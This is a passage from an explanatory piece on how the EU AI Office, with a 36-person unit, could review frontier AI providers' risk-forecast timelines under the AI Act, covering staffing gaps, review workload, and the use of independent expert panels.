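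### Too few skilled officials

The unit with the new powers had 36 staff shortly before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI Office's safety unit. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose AI by 2030. The Commission is adding staff, according to the headline of Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, but it competes with AI companies for the same experts.

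In a statement that the Future of Life Institute publishes with the code, the chairs complained that constant deadlines left nobody at the AI Office responsible for studying frontier AI and its implications for the office. They proposed a foresight unit of people with strong technical records. Without such people, an official can confirm that a provider has filled in every field of a forecast but may miss an absurd central assumption.

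The lighter checks do not need a large team. The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers. Ten providers with four risks each would submit 40 timelines, and an official who spent half a day on each could read them all in 20 working days. Forty forecasts are too few to measure the industry's calibration, because a single breakthrough could make most of them wrong.

A full investigation takes far more staff time. METR spent about 28 person-weeks on Anthropic. At that rate, investigating ten companies would occupy roughly six people for a year, a sixth of the 36-person unit. The AI Office could instead examine two or three companies a year, choosing one at random and the others because their timelines had changed sharply or conflicted with other statements. It can also draw on its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, who may ask the Commission to request information from a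 provider. Panel members would need to disclose any ties to the companies, since many of the people who understand these forecasts best have worked for the companies that make them.
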